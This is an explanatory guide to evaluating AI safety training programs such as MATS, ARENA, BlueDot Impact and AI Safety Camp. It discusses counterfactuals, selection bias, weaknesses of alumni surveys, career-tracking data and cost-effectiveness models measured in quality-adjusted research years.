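# How to evaluate AI safety field-building and training programs

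## What AI safety training programs do and what an evaluation must show

AI safety is a field of research and policy work that aims to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Its training programs recruit people, often students, software engineers and researchers from neighboring disciplines, and prepare them to work in the field. These programs are a form of field-building, which is work meant to increase the number or ability of people in a field rather than to do its research directly.

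One of the main funders is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Asya Bergal, who works on its capacity-building team, writes that the team gave away more than $150 million in 2025 and now focuses mostly on AI. Bergal's case for the spending begins with the multiplier argument, which is that someone who spends a little time drawing an equally talented friend into safety work for life nearly doubles their own lifetime contribution. Bergal calls this the naive version and adds that it depends on how good the person's own research would have been and how easy it is to persuade others. It also depends on whether the friend would have joined anyway, and determining that is the hard part of evaluating any training program.

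### Formats and scale

Part-time courses are the lightest format. BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety* is a free 30-hour online course, usually spread over six weeks, though there is also a six-day version. Each week, participants read and write for two or three hours, then join about eight others and a facilitator for a two-hour video discussion. BlueDot Impact has trained more than 10,000 people across its courses since 2022 and has raised $71 million.

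A bootcamp is full-time, lasts from one to several weeks and focuses on technical skills. ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, held its ninth round in London from October 5 to November 6, 2026, with places for about 30 people. The first week was an optional review of neural networks. Participants then spent a week each on the inner workings of language models, reinforcement learning and testing models for dangerous behavior. They did much of this work by programming in pairs. The final week was for a project. ARENA pays no stipend but covers travel, housing and food.

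Mentored research fellowships are longer and cost much more per person. The best known is MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security). MATS's *Summer 2026* describes a cohort of 120 fellows and 100 mentors, the largest so far, working full-time for 10 to 12 weeks in Berkeley and London. Each fellow carries out a research project and meets a mentor for at least an hour a week. Some go on to a funded extension of 6 to 12 months. Each summer fellow was to receive a $15,000 stipend, $12,000 of computing time, housing and meals. At 40 hours a week, a 12-week fellowship takes 480 hours, sixteen times as long as the BlueDot course, so the two are unlikely to have effects of similar size.

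AI safety training programs are hard to get into. According to MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?*, 2,203 people applied for summer 2026 and 804 reached the stage at which mentors review applications. Mentors ranked 189 of the 804. MATS made offers to 126, or 5.7% of all applicants, and waitlisted the other 63. In *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, Żurek (2026) estimates that many other fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, and expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to complete research fellowships in 2026.

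People also move from one type of program to another. BlueDot presents its course as preparation for fellowships such as MATS, and ARENA's list of successful alumni includes people who later became MATS fellows. One researcher may attend all three programs and be counted in each one's alumni figures.

### What a program may be trying to do

ARENA's four stated goals are to find good participants, raise their skills, integrate them into the AI safety community and speed up their move into the field. Most programs have a similar mix of goals, which makes them harder to evaluate because different goals need different measurements.

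The first aim is to bring in people who would not otherwise have entered the field. An evaluation should compare the share of participants working in the field some years later with the share among similar people who did not attend. A program that takes this aim seriously will look for people who are unlikely to enter on their own, which may lower its placement rate. If 40% of its participants enter the field and only 5% would have done so otherwise, it adds 35 people per 100 participants. A program that places 80% adds only 15 per 100 if 65% of its participants would have entered anyway.

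Bringing people into the field sooner is a different goal. Ryan Kidd, who co-leads MATS, wrote in a comment on Thomas-Walters (2026), *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, that MATS's main goal is to get talent into safety careers as fast as possible, rather than to be the sole reason anyone gets hired. The right measure for this goal is the time gained. Suppose a fellowship moves 20 people into their first safety job at month 12 instead of month 24. A comparison at month 18 would show 20 extra people in the field, and a comparison at month 30 would show none. Neither measures the gain, which is 20 person-years of work.

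Evaluating a program that aims to raise skill needs a test of skill, ideally a piece of work that graders mark without knowing who took the program. Job outcomes are a poor substitute because a program can help people get hired without making them better at research. When MATS surveyed its alumni in 2025, 32 credited the program with increased research or technical skill, 30 with a stronger résumé, 24 with professional connections and 21 with a reference from a mentor. The survey was opt-in and the answers are opinions, but they suggest that skill and credentials both matter to alumni.

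Programs also screen talent for employers. An organization with two hundred applications and one recruiter can save a lot of effort by looking first at people whom a selective fellowship has already chosen and watched at work. This benefit could be real even if the fellows learned nothing, and it may not show up in data about them, so evaluators need to ask employers how much time they saved and whether they hired better people.

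The remaining aim, starting new organizations, is the hardest to count. MATS estimates that around 10% of its alumni have co-founded an organization, including Apollo Research, and it first ran a track for founders and field-builders in its Autumn 2026 cohort. At that rate, a 120-person cohort would produce about 12 founders, whose organizations may differ in importance by a factor of a hundred. An evaluator has to follow each organization for years and ask whether it would have existed without the program and, if so, when.

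### The counterfactual, and why a placement rate is not an effect

The counterfactual is what would have happened to the same people, or the same jobs, without the program. The effect of a program is the difference between what did happen and the counterfactual. (The clause about jobs matters because an equally good candidate might have filled the post a participant took.)

Programs mostly publish placement rates. MATS, for example, states that 75% of its alumni from before 2026 now work in AI alignment, transparency and security. Estimating the program's effect also requires the share of those same alumni who would be working in these fields if MATS had never admitted them. If that share is 10%, MATS redirected most of their careers, but if it is 70%, MATS redirected very few. The placement rate is equally compatible with both, and collecting it more carefully would not help, because no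 one can observe what the alumni would have done without MATS.

The missing number is probably not small, because fellowships select people who already look like promising safety researchers from among those who chose to apply. Thomas-Walters quotes Jamie Bernardi, who ran a BlueDot course, as saying that "people take your course because they're already interested in the topic". People rejected from one program can also usually find another way into the field. MATS encourages unsuccessful applicants to try again and says it routinely accepts people who have applied numerous times, and there are many other fellowships. For most admitted applicants, then, the realistic alternative to MATS is another program or a later cohort, rather than no training. An evaluation should specify which alternative it uses, because the effect of MATS could be near zero compared with a rival fellowship but large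 compared with no training.

An obvious improvement is to compare participants with rejected applicants. Thomas-Walters found that none of 17 AI safety programs had published such a comparison. It would still need careful reading. Suppose a program admits 100 people and rejects 100 others.

| Group | In safety jobs two years later | Can anyone observe it? |
|---|---|---|
| Admitted, with the program (A₁) | 80 of 100 | Yes |
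| Admitted, had there been no program (A₀) | 65 of 100 | No |
| Rejected, without the program (R₀) | 40 of 100 | Yes |

The evaluator sees a gap of 40 percentage points between participants (80%) and others (40%). The program's effect on participants is only 15 points, because 65 of the 100 would have found safety jobs anyway. The other 25 points are selection bias, the part of the difference that existed before the program began. This bias arose because the program picked people who were already more likely to succeed.

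The split holds in general. Jakiela (2025), in *Selection Bias*, derives it by subtracting and adding back the unobserved quantity, in this case A₀, which leaves the total unchanged:

A₁ − R₀ = (A₁ − A₀) + (A₀ − R₀)

80 − 40 = (80 − 65) + (65 − 40) = 15 + 25

The first bracket is the average effect on participants and the second is selection bias. Since A₀ appears in both, data on these two groups cannot show how much of the 40 points comes from each bracket. Every serious evaluation design is a way to estimate A₀, usually from people who did not take the program but resemble those who did.

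Selection can easily account for more of the earnings gap between participants and non-participants than the training itself does. The lecture slides *Potential Outcomes and Causal Inference* give an example with four workers, each of whom would earn exactly $10,000 more with job training. The two who enroll earn $40,000 and $50,000 afterward, and the two who don't earn $10,000 and $20,000. The average gap is $30,000, three times the true effect, because the two who enrolled would have earned $20,000 more on average than the others even without training.

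The bias can also run the other way. Kidd says the strongest candidates would presumably skip MATS if they had a better option, such as an immediate job offer. An evaluator who compared fellows with people who turned down a place might therefore find that the fellows did worse, even if the fellowship had helped all of them.

### Average and marginal effects

The 15 points in the example are an average over everyone admitted, and the effect may vary widely among participants. Suppose that 80% of the 50 participants with the highest application scores would have found safety jobs anyway, and 85% do with the program. Among the other 50 participants, half would have found safety jobs anyway, and 75% do with the program. The effect is then 5 points in the upper half and 25 in the lower half, which averages 15.

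A funder deciding whether to run the program at all needs the average effect on all participants, because closing it would take the benefit away from all of them. To decide whether to pay for ten more places, the funder needs the effect on the marginal participant, the person who gets in only because the program grew. In this example that person probably gains about 25 points, so expanding the program could be a good use of money even if the average effect looks disappointing. The cost of expanding also depends on the program. A bootcamp may be able to add a few people cheaply, but a fellowship with 120 fellows and 100 mentors must either recruit more mentors or give each fellow less of a mentor's time, which could reduce the effect on everyone else.

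It is far from certain that real programs follow this pattern. The example counts every job equally, but organizers who expect two or three people in a cohort to produce most of its valuable research could argue that the program exists mainly for them, and that speeding them up even slightly outweighs any effect on applicants near the admission cutoff. But the most impressive applicants are also the most likely to have entered the field without help. This disagreement is about facts, and it matters in practice because a study of people near the cutoff estimates the marginal effect, which may be very different from the average effect.

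### Effect sizes and confidence intervals

Studies of training report their results in a few standard units. The natural unit for a job outcome is the percentage point. A rise from 65% to 80% is 15 percentage points. Calling it a 23% increase relative to the starting rate is also correct, but it sounds more impressive and causes confusion.

Test scores have no natural unit, so researchers often express differences between them in standard deviations (SDs). The SD measures how widely values spread around their mean, and is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean. If test scores have a mean of 60 and an SD of 10, and follow the usual bell curve, about two-thirds of people score between 50 and 70. An effect size is the difference a program makes, in SDs of the outcome or in percentage points. A course that raises the average score on this test by 3 points has an effect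 size of 0.3 SD, enough to move a person from the middle of the group to about the 62nd percentile. Using SDs allows researchers to compare results from different tests, but with some caution, since the same gain in points produces a larger effect size in a group whose scores vary less.

A yes-or-no outcome also has an SD. If a share p of people have the job, the SD is the square root of p(1 − p), or about 0.48 when p is 65%. The 15-point effect in the example is therefore roughly 0.3 SD.

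Any estimate from a limited number of people depends partly on chance, and a confidence interval is a range around the estimate that allows for this. The usual 95% interval comes from a procedure that would capture the true value about 95% of the time if the same study were repeated many times. Suppose a program filled its places by lottery, so that winners and losers were alike to begin with, and 80 of 100 winners found safety jobs, compared with 65 of 100 losers. The estimated effect would be 15 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 3 to 27. With only 30 people in each group, the size of an ARENA cohort, roughly the same percentages would give an interval from about −7 to 37, which is consistent with anything from a slightly harmful program to a very effective one.

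The confidence interval accounts only for chance. For the comparison of admitted with rejected applicants (80 out of 100 against 40 out of 100), it runs from about 28 to 52 points, well above the true effect of 15. Following ten thousand applicants instead of two hundred would narrow the interval around the incorrect estimate of 40 points.

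## What alumni surveys report

Most public evidence about the outcomes of AI safety training comes from participants' own reports. Programs survey their alumni months or years later and publish the share who now work in the field. Some also ask for a self-reported counterfactual, the participant's estimate of what would have happened without the program.

### The 2026 audit of 17 programs

In *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, Laura Thomas-Walters reviewed what 17 programs had published about their results, including MATS, ARENA, BlueDot Impact and smaller fellowships such as LASR Labs and Talos. Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist who was new to AI safety and had no stake in any of the programs, used AI to find and extract the figures, then checked each one against the live web page.

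| What the program had published | Programs, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Any comparison group, including a follow-up of rejected applicants | 0 |
| The response rate of the survey behind its outcome claims | 2 |
| A full cost per outcome, including overheads | 1 |
| Outcome measures chosen before a cohort began | 0 |
| Caveats about method next to the headline figure | 2 |

Every program that mentions a counterfactual relies on participants' own estimates. Thomas-Walters proposes studying what happened to applicants who were narrowly rejected. Any of the 17 programs could do this, because they all score their applicants, reject most of them and hold their contact details.

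Checking extracted figures catches mistakes in what a search found, but not documents it missed. The zero in the top row is still probably right. Ryan Kidd of MATS and staff at ML4Good, a bootcamp provider outside the 17, both replied publicly to the audit, and neither pointed to a published comparison group. But the audit covers only public material, so a program with a careful private evaluation gets the same score as a program with none.

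Thomas-Walters also argues that better-funded programs evaluate themselves less rigorously. AI Safety Camp, which dates from 2018 and seems to be the oldest of the 17, operates on $60,000 to $300,000 a year and has never had a grant from a major funder. It is the only one that commissioned an outside assessment and published it in full, including the estimate least flattering to itself. Kairos had just raised $50 million on the basis of what it called a "shallow retrospective" of around 80 people. These are only a few cases, and MATS doesn't fit the pattern. Kidd says it has the most money of these programs, and Thomas-Walters counts it among the most transparent. Kidd thinks AI Safety Camp had a reason to commission an assessment that richer programs lacked, because its fundraising had mostly failed. If so, funders could give richer programs a reason by making publication a condition of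 their grants.

The highest placement rates tend to appear in the least careful documents. LASR Labs states only in its recruitment posts that 90% of its alumni have gone on to work in AI safety or security, and Talos gives a figure of 70% (58 of 83 alumni) in a donation appeal. Neither has published an impact report. MATS and ARENA do publish reports, which give lower figures and state their limitations. Thomas-Walters also found that several programs gave different figures for the same outcome in different places, and attributed this to updates rather than dishonesty.

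The audit has already led one program, ML4Good, to publish more. ML4Good runs eight-day bootcamps for about 20 people each. In its call for applications for summer 2026, ML4Good (2026) listed the UK's AI Safety Institute and the European Commission among its alumni's employers but did not say how many alumni had gone to either. After the audit appeared, it released an impact assessment that it had previously used only in a funding application. ML4Good says the assessment includes a survey response rate, an attempt to extrapolate to alumni who did not answer, a full cost per outcome and caveats about method. It chose its outcome measures before the survey but after the cohorts had run. It has no comparison group yet but aims to add one for its next cohort.

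### What MATS alumni said

The most detailed public survey is still the one MATS conducted in early to mid-2024 among alumni of its first four programs, held from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023. Seventy-two people answered, a response rate of 46%, which implies about 157 alumni in all. MATS reports that 78% of respondents were doing alignment work, meaning research on making AI systems behave as people intend. That figure combines 49% who chose "working/interning on AI alignment/control" and 29% who chose "conducting alignment research independently".

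The 29% figure for independent researchers is hard to interpret because an independent researcher may have a generous grant or may be between jobs. One respondent had been applying for safety positions for years and found living on short-term grants too stressful. The survey's hiring figures are also lower than the headline suggests. Since MATS, 54% of respondents had applied for a job and got past the first interview, and 64% of those who gave details had accepted an offer, which is at most 25 people.

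To assess its counterfactual impact, MATS asked alumni to choose from a list of ways it had influenced an outcome. One option was "Probably no version of this would have happened otherwise", and another replaced "probably" with "possibly". Other options covered speed (less or more than six months sooner) and quality (somewhat or much higher). Of the respondents, 78% said that their publication possibly or probably would not have happened without MATS, which matches the earlier 78% figure by coincidence. MATS sped up publication by more than six months for 10% and by one to six months for 14%, according to their responses. These groups overlap because alumni could choose more than one option.

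Combining "possibly" and "probably" hides most of what a reader needs to know. Suppose "possibly" means a 20% chance that the publication depended on MATS and "probably" means 80%. If 60 of every 100 respondents said "possibly" and 18 said "probably", about 26 publications per 100 would be due to MATS. If 18 said "possibly" and 60 said "probably", it would be about 52. MATS presumably has the split and could publish it.

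A larger problem is that the question is about one particular publication. Almost any paper depends on the mentor, the collaborators and the month in which its author began, so alumni can truthfully say that theirs would not exist without MATS, even though they might have written a different one of equal value. The most common type of publication was a post on LessWrong, a web forum where many safety researchers share their work, and most people who write one such post could have written another. It would be better to ask alumni how much research they would have produced elsewhere, and how good it would have been.

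The 2024 survey also found that 30% of alumni would have come to MATS without a stipend. Thomas-Walters considers this possibly the most significant finding in the report, because people that motivated are the most likely to have entered the field another way. The inference is reasonable but not very strong, since someone might be willing to work unpaid because they saw no other way in.

MATS surveyed its alumni again in the third quarter of 2025 and got 123 responses, but gave no response rate. Its published analysis covers the 106 responses from the fourth cohort onward. Among the separate reasons alumni gave for crediting MATS, increased skill came first with 32 mentions, slightly ahead of a stronger résumé. In its written takeaways, MATS instead puts connections and résumés at the top and says that alumni named skill less often. Skill does come second if résumés, connections and references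 are combined into one category, which has 75 mentions, but the separate counts are a better guide than the takeaways.

The employment figures from the same survey have a more serious problem. Across cohorts, they add up to about 101 of the 106 respondents at AI safety organizations and about 86 at frontier labs, the companies that build the most advanced models. At least 81 people would have to be in both groups. A safety researcher at a frontier lab could reasonably count twice, but three-quarters of the respondents are very unlikely to be in that position. The takeaways give a lower range for safety organizations, from 50% to somewhat over 80%. The figures are not reliable as placement rates until MATS reconciles them.

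In most of the earlier MATS cohorts, at least 70% of respondents had published something since the program, compared with 33% in the latest cohort. This drop is weak evidence that the program has changed, because recent alumni have had less time to publish and MATS counted blank answers as "no".

### The alumni who did not answer

Just over half of the alumni in the 2024 survey did not reply. The survey alone can't show what they were doing, but it does set limits on the true share in alignment work. The lowest possible figure assumes that none of the nonrespondents were doing such work, and the highest assumes that all of them were:

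Lowest: 0.46 × 0.78 = 36%

Highest: 0.36 + 0.54 = 90%

Of about 157 alumni, 56 said they were doing alignment work, and another 85 who did not answer might have been. The lower and upper limits are therefore 54 percentage points apart, which is the share of alumni who did not answer. More respondents would not narrow this gap unless the response rate also rose. A survey of 1,570 alumni with 720 replies would have the same limits. An ordinary confidence interval for 56 out of 72 respondents runs from about 68% to 87%, which looks more reassuring, but it assumes that the people who replied were a random sample.

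Alumni who didn't respond were probably less likely to be doing alignment work than those who did. People who have left the field have less reason to fill in a survey about it, and MATS describes the respondents to its 2025 survey as heavily skewed toward engaged and successful alumni. If nonrespondents in 2024 were half as likely as respondents to be doing alignment work, the share among all alumni would be 57%. Some very successful alumni also ignore surveys, so the bias could be smaller than this assumes.

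Late replies to a survey give some indication of how people who never reply would have answered. MATS reports that one of the 72 respondents worked on AI capabilities, which means making systems more powerful rather than safer. Two more alumni from the same cohorts gave that answer, but MATS left them out of its statistics because they first completed the survey in September 2024. Including them would raise the share from 1.4% to 4.1%. MATS cautions that adding only those two would be misleading, because several other late replies are also missing. It could check whether late respondents are more likely to work on capabilities by comparing everyone who answered late with everyone who answered early.

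Evaluators can avoid most of this uncertainty by looking up what alumni are doing now. MATS said in 2024 that it was separately researching where each alumnus had ended up, since this information is usually public. Chris Clay did the same for more than 600 fellows and alumni of nine fellowships in *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, and preliminarily estimated that around 80% of alumni were still in AI safety. Clay did not estimate how many would have been working in the field without the fellowships, and asked for collaborators to work on that question.

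A percentage is also hard to interpret when a program doesn't define the outcome or say whom it counted. BlueDot Impact has stated that 25% of its graduates "land impactful roles within six months", but Thomas-Walters found no definition of an impactful role, no denominator and no method. An older course shows how much the denominator matters. In 2021 EA Cambridge, an effective altruism group, ran a seven-week online seminar on the safety of advanced AI. It accepted 168 people, of whom about 120 attended at least three-quarters of the discussions and 83 filled in the feedback form. A 25% placement rate on that course would mean 42 people if it were based on everyone accepted, about 30 if based on regular attenders and 21 if based on those who filled in the form.

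### Why people judge their own counterfactual badly

No AI safety program has published a comparison group, so alumni's estimates can't be checked against anything. The case against those estimates therefore relies on reasoning about what people are able to know, but it is fairly strong.

To estimate what they would have done without the program, alumni would need to know which other programs would have admitted them and which jobs would have come up. Unlike rejected applicants, they never find this out. It is natural for alumni to compare their lives now with their lives before the program and credit it with the whole change, although many were already entering the field when they applied. The outside assessment of AI Safety Camp raises this problem with the program's own headline number, since even participants whose involvement jumped afterward may not have needed the camp.

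Credit is also difficult to divide when someone attends several programs, so adding up self-reports across programs can give the wrong total. Suppose a researcher took a BlueDot course, then ARENA, then MATS. If each step was necessary for the next, the researcher can truthfully tell all three programs that they made the difference, and their impact reports will add up to three additional researchers instead of one. If any one of the three would have been enough, the researcher can truthfully tell each program that it changed nothing, and the total will be zero, even though the three together brought someone into the field.

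Alumni also have reasons to rate a program favorably, since it may be a source of references, funding or friends. EA Cambridge wanted to know whether its seminar had made people more likely to pursue a career in AI safety, but suspected that applicants would exaggerate their interest to get in. It therefore used the closing survey to ask participants how likely they had been to pursue such a career before the seminar and how likely they were now, and found an average increase of 10%. Asking at the end removes the incentive to exaggerate at the start, but it relies on memory, and people who enjoyed the course may recall having been less committed than they were. Only about half of the participants answered. If the others had not changed their minds at all, the average increase across all participants would be about 5%.

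Alumni can also give programs too little credit, because people like to think that they would have succeeded on their own. Since the errors can go in both directions, an evaluator can't correct for them by, say, cutting every self-reported effect in half.

Founders' accounts deserve more weight than some other self-reports because founders can often say whom they met and when, and an evaluator can check such details with other people. Marius Hobbhahn, a co-founder of the safety organization Apollo Research, told MATS that Apollo "would counterfactually not exist without MATS". Jesse Hoogland of Timaeus, another research organization, thought that something like its agenda would probably have emerged anyway, but more than a year later. MATS and Kidd chose which quotations to share, however, so these don't show how often founders would say the same.

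Asya Bergal's *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* cites surveys by Coefficient Giving, along with many individual conversations, as evidence that past programs had large and predictable effects on people who now work on AI safety. Such evidence can show which programs these people remember as important, but it can't show how often a program works because it leaves out everyone who took the same programs and went on to do something else. A course credited by 50 current researchers looks very effective if 100 people took it, but much less so if 5,000 did.

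Programs could get better answers by asking earlier. An application form could ask applicants what they would do if rejected, and how likely they would then be to work in AI safety 18 months later. The program could later compare rejected applicants' forecasts with what they did, to learn how far to trust such forecasts.

### What surveys are good for

Participants know a lot about what happened during a program, even if they know little about what would have happened without it. In the 2024 survey, 63% of MATS respondents had met a research collaborator through the program, and 82% called their peers the most valuable part of it or a significant part of its value, compared with 72% for mentorship. Mentors who provided less value generally had very little time for their scholars or less mentoring experience. MATS can act on these findings without knowing its counterfactual effect. Evaluators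 can also use the answers to decide what to measure in a more rigorous study. If alumni say that collaborators mattered most, an evaluator can check whether participants go on to write more joint papers than similar people who did not attend.

Feedback is also an easy way to find faults. Most participants at EA Cambridge skipped the weekly exercises or got little from them, because facilitators never brought the exercises up in discussions. Speaker events drew only about 30 people, mainly because they were held at bad times for participants in other time zones or announced too late. Some participants wanted more time and support for their final projects.

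Surveys can also uncover harm if they include a question about it. MATS asked alumni whether the program had "a negative effect on any of the outcomes" they had reported, and gave worse publications and weaker career prospects as examples. Many said no. One person thought they might have improved more as an engineer by staying in their old job. Another said that leaving for MATS had slightly affected their relationship with their PhD supervisor, and a third felt afterward that they had no place in the AI safety community and became less involved. A placement rate would not have captured these effects. The people with the worst experiences may also be the least likely to reply, so a survey can show that a harm occurs but will probably understate how common it is.

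### Evaluations that funders have not published

The strongest reply to the audit is that better evidence exists in private. According to Kidd, Coefficient Giving has investigated MATS's impact several times in great detail but never released the investigations, and Kidd expects that it has done the same for its other large grantees. Kidd also doubted that an independent evaluation would necessarily be better. The field aims to reduce the risk of catastrophe, which nobody can observe directly in the near term. Judging whether a piece of research helps takes technical and strategic knowledge that few general evaluators have, and safety researchers disagree about whether some widely used methods do more good than harm.

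Others in the discussion distinguished choosing the best available grant from measuring what a program caused. A funder can reasonably fund the most promising of ten programs without knowing the effect of any of them. Kidd agreed that an independent analysis by a capable team would be better than one by the program or its funder, but thought such a team would be hard to hire. Kidd would be willing to fund one if MATS did not have an obvious conflict of interest.

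Expertise in AI safety matters much more for judging the quality of research than for finding out whether someone has a job in the field, which is the outcome most programs advertise. The private investigations may be excellent, but outsiders can't give them much weight without knowing how the investigators estimated what fellows would have done otherwise. If the investigations relied on interviews with alumni, they share the weaknesses of the public surveys. Coefficient Giving could release the methods and overall results without naming anyone, which would also let other programs and donors learn from them. ML4Good's assessment also began as a private document for a funder.

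## Career tracking and cost-effectiveness models

Evaluators can track many participants' careers without surveying them, because researchers publish under their own names and often list their jobs online. This avoids the problems of alumni not responding to surveys or remembering a program too favorably. But publications and job histories don't provide a comparison group either, so evaluators who use them to estimate a program's effect have to judge what participants would have done without it.

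### The AI Safety Camp assessment

AI Safety Camp forms teams of people interested in AI safety, who spend a few weeks on a research project and write up what they find. Its organizers paid Arb Research $10,000 to assess it. Holton and Yagudin, who wrote the assessment, disclosed that Arb's two directors (Yagudin is one) had attended the camp and had friends in the community. Holton investigated independently, although the directors and the camp's organizers could comment before publication.

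Only 24 of 249 past participants answered Arb's survey, so the assessment relies mostly on career records. Arb looked up 101 people from the fourth, fifth and sixth camps, which all ran online and were old enough for participants' later research to have appeared. Twenty-one of them first published on AI or AI safety after the camp, not counting the camp project or work that grew out of it. Arb then removed people who already had research experience in AI or a related field. That left eight (7.9%) whose careers the camp had plausibly changed. Holton concluded that the camp turns 5 to 10% of participants into safety researchers who would not otherwise have joined the field, and was 70% confident in that range.

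From the same records, a program could advertise a 66% success rate, because 67 of the 101 people had written something about AI or AI safety, if forum posts count. The 8% figure is lower only because it uses stricter rules about whom to credit.

Those rules are sensible, but they can't show what would have happened without the camp. An applicant with no publications may be a student starting a research career who would have published a first paper within a few years anyway. The rules may also exclude real successes, such as an experienced AI researcher who switched to safety because of the camp, or an engineer whose safety job produces no papers. Holton and Yagudin acknowledge this uncertainty and add that the small sample makes most of their estimates noisy. With eight successes out of 101, the 95% interval from sampling error alone is about 4% to 15%. Still, Holton had expected virtually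 everyone to be on the way into safety research already, and was surprised by the number of clear exceptions.

### Cost per researcher

Arb estimated the cost of each new researcher by dividing the camp's annual budget by the number of researchers it produces. The organizers had proposed spending $60,000 to $300,000 a year, and Arb assumed about 100 participants. At 5 to 10 new researchers a year, each could cost from $6,000 to $60,000. The assessment's headline range of $12,000 to $30,000 is narrower because it pairs the low budget with the low success rate and the high budget with the high one.

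The choice of success rate matters even more than the budget. These are the costs per new researcher under three rates that appear in the assessment:

| How to count a new researcher | Share of participants | Cost at $60,000 a year | Cost at $300,000 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published on AI or AI safety only after the camp | 20.8% | $2,900 | $14,400 |
| Also had no earlier research experience | 7.9% | $7,600 | $37,900 |
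| Called the camp pivotal in the survey, assuming no change among those who did not reply | 1.6% | $37,400 | $187,000 |

The highest figure is about 65 times the lowest. The bottom row is deliberately pessimistic and the top row is optimistic, but a funder can't tell from career records alone where the true figure falls between them.

Holton and Yagudin compared the camp with the Long-Term Future Fund, a charitable fund that then paid about $53,000 a year for someone to retrain in AI safety and $80,000 for a working researcher. They tentatively concluded that creating a researcher through the camp was slightly better value than funding a typical safety project. MATS objected that a funder can't choose between producing researchers and paying them, since each is useless without the other, and that mentoring limits the field more than money does. The objection is a good one, because a new researcher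 needs a salary every year and the $12,000 to $30,000 covers only the start of the career. Holton and Yagudin acknowledge that the camp's value depends on who pays for the rest of that career, and that they couldn't judge the quality of the new researchers' work.

They also agreed that the cost per researcher is hard to compare between the camp and MATS, because many people attend one after the other. Chris Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* found nine people who had gone directly from one to the other. Each program could count all nine as researchers it had produced, and its cost per researcher would then look lower than the cost of putting one person through both.

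### Clay's alumni dataset

Clay's dataset is much larger than Arb's, with 647 LinkedIn profiles from nine fellowships, including 218 from MATS and 118 from GovAI, which trains people in AI policy research. Clay estimates that these profiles represent a third to a half of all alumni. The figure of about 80% still working in AI safety is preliminary, because Clay produced it quickly, using AI tools to extract the data and subjective judgment to decide what counted as safety work.

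Looking people up avoids the problem of unanswered surveys but misses people whose profiles can't be found. A commenter pointed out that MATS reported 446 alumni, more than twice as many as Clay found. The others may have left the field and dropped MATS from their profiles, or may be senior enough to want fewer messages from strangers. The commenter thought the first explanation was more likely. If the profiles cover half of all alumni, the share still in the field could be between 40% and 90%.

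The dataset is more informative about how people move between programs. About a fifth of the fellows (139) had done at least one other fellowship, and 72 had done one afterward. Among ERA fellows, 20% went on to another fellowship, compared with 7% of MATS fellows. If a retention rate counts further fellowships, a program may appear to keep people in the field before any of them has a lasting job. An evaluator could avoid this by counting further training separately from employment.

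Clay leaves the counterfactual question open, although several fellowship leaders said they badly want an answer. More profiles of fellows, however complete, would not answer it.

### Quality-adjusted research years

A cost-per-researcher figure gives the same weight to someone who stays in the field for one year as to someone who stays for thirty. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published models meant to account for this and several other differences. Their programs and prices are now out of date, but the models are still a useful example of the method. The center's *Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research* measures benefits in quality-adjusted research years, or QARYs. One QARY is a year of full-time work (40 hours a week for 50 weeks) by a research scientist of average ability in machine learning. The scientist must be at peak productivity,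 do the work now, remain in the AI profession, and study something as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness (making AI systems resist inputs designed to fool them).

Work that differs from this standard counts for more or less. The total for one participant is:

QARYs = scientist-equivalence × ability × ∫₀⁶⁰ (labor × relevance × productivity × time discount × chance of staying in AI) dt

The integral adds up the participant's research over the next 60 years. Scientist-equivalence is the value of an hour of a person's work relative to an hour of a scientist's. The Center set it at 1 for scientists, 10 for professors and 0.1 for engineers and PhD students. The modelers calculated the total with and without the program, then divided the difference by the program's cost in millions of dollars.

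The simplest example is a $100,000 program for 100 scientists whose research is irrelevant to safety. Each has a 1% chance of switching to adversarial robustness because of the program, and would then work on it for 60 years. With no other adjustments, the program produces 0.01 × 60 = 0.6 quality-adjusted research years (QARYs) per participant. That makes 60 QARYs in total, or 600 per $1 million.

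The Center's results for some real programs and one hypothetical grant were:

| Program | Cost | QARYs | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas Fellowship for high school students | $9,000,000 | 43 | 4.7 |
| MLSS, a summer course for undergraduates | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
| One year's funding for a talented scientist (hypothetical) | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
| Research stipends for undergraduates | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
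| Trojan Detection Challenge, a competition to find hidden behavior in AI models | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
| Workshop at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| Social event at NeurIPS | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |

Taken literally, the estimates imply that a $5,200 social event produced more than three times as much safety research per dollar as a $9 million fellowship, mainly because the event cost only about $15 per attendee. Dividing by such a small cost makes even a slight benefit look very large, so the result depends heavily on whether that benefit was real.

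### Where the numbers came from

The Center estimated that benefit, which nobody had measured, by asking people who ran such programs what they believed participants worked on and how the program might have changed it, then adjusting the answers to make them consistent. The modelers called their assumptions "first-pass guesses" and wrote that most came secondhand "following a short moment of thought". They also warned that their method was not a robust way to estimate something as important as relevance, and that switching between two plausible views of relevance could change a program's estimated impact more than a thousandfold.

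In the discussion of the Center for AI Safety models, a commenter who had examined the code questioned the figure for the social. For it to hold, the commenter calculated, attending would have to make a person's research about 25% more relevant to safety and be worth about half a QARY per attendee. Both seemed surprisingly high for a social event, and they seem higher still because the Center's rough count of attendees included anyone who stayed longer than five minutes. The commenter acknowledged that a valuable collaboration might have begun there. The result is proportional to the gain in relevance, so the social would fall below the competition if the true gain were less than about a third of 1%.

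The results also depend on how much research now is worth compared with research later. The Center for AI Safety treated research as 20% less valuable for each year of delay, partly because early work can shape a young field. Others might argue that the best safety research will need more advanced AI systems to study. The Center calculated the effect of the rate for an undergraduate who will finish a PhD in eight years. At its own discount rate, a year of the student's research then would be worth about 0.17 years of research today. If research instead became 20% more valuable each year, it would be worth about 4.3 years. Changing the rate can therefore reverse the ranking of student and professional programs, though the professional programs stay in the same order among themselves.

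An exchange about AI Safety Camp shows how much such estimates can change without new information about participants. Commenting on their own assessment, one author guessed that each new researcher would contribute 10 QARYs at a cost of $30,000, or 333 QARYs per $1 million. A reader replied that ten discounted years were impossible, because at a 20% discount rate even an endless career adds up to only five. The reader added that the Center counted engineers as a tenth of a scientist. The author cut the estimate by more than three-quarters, to about 75 QARYs per $1 million, and noted that a three-year delay before people entered the field would halve it again.

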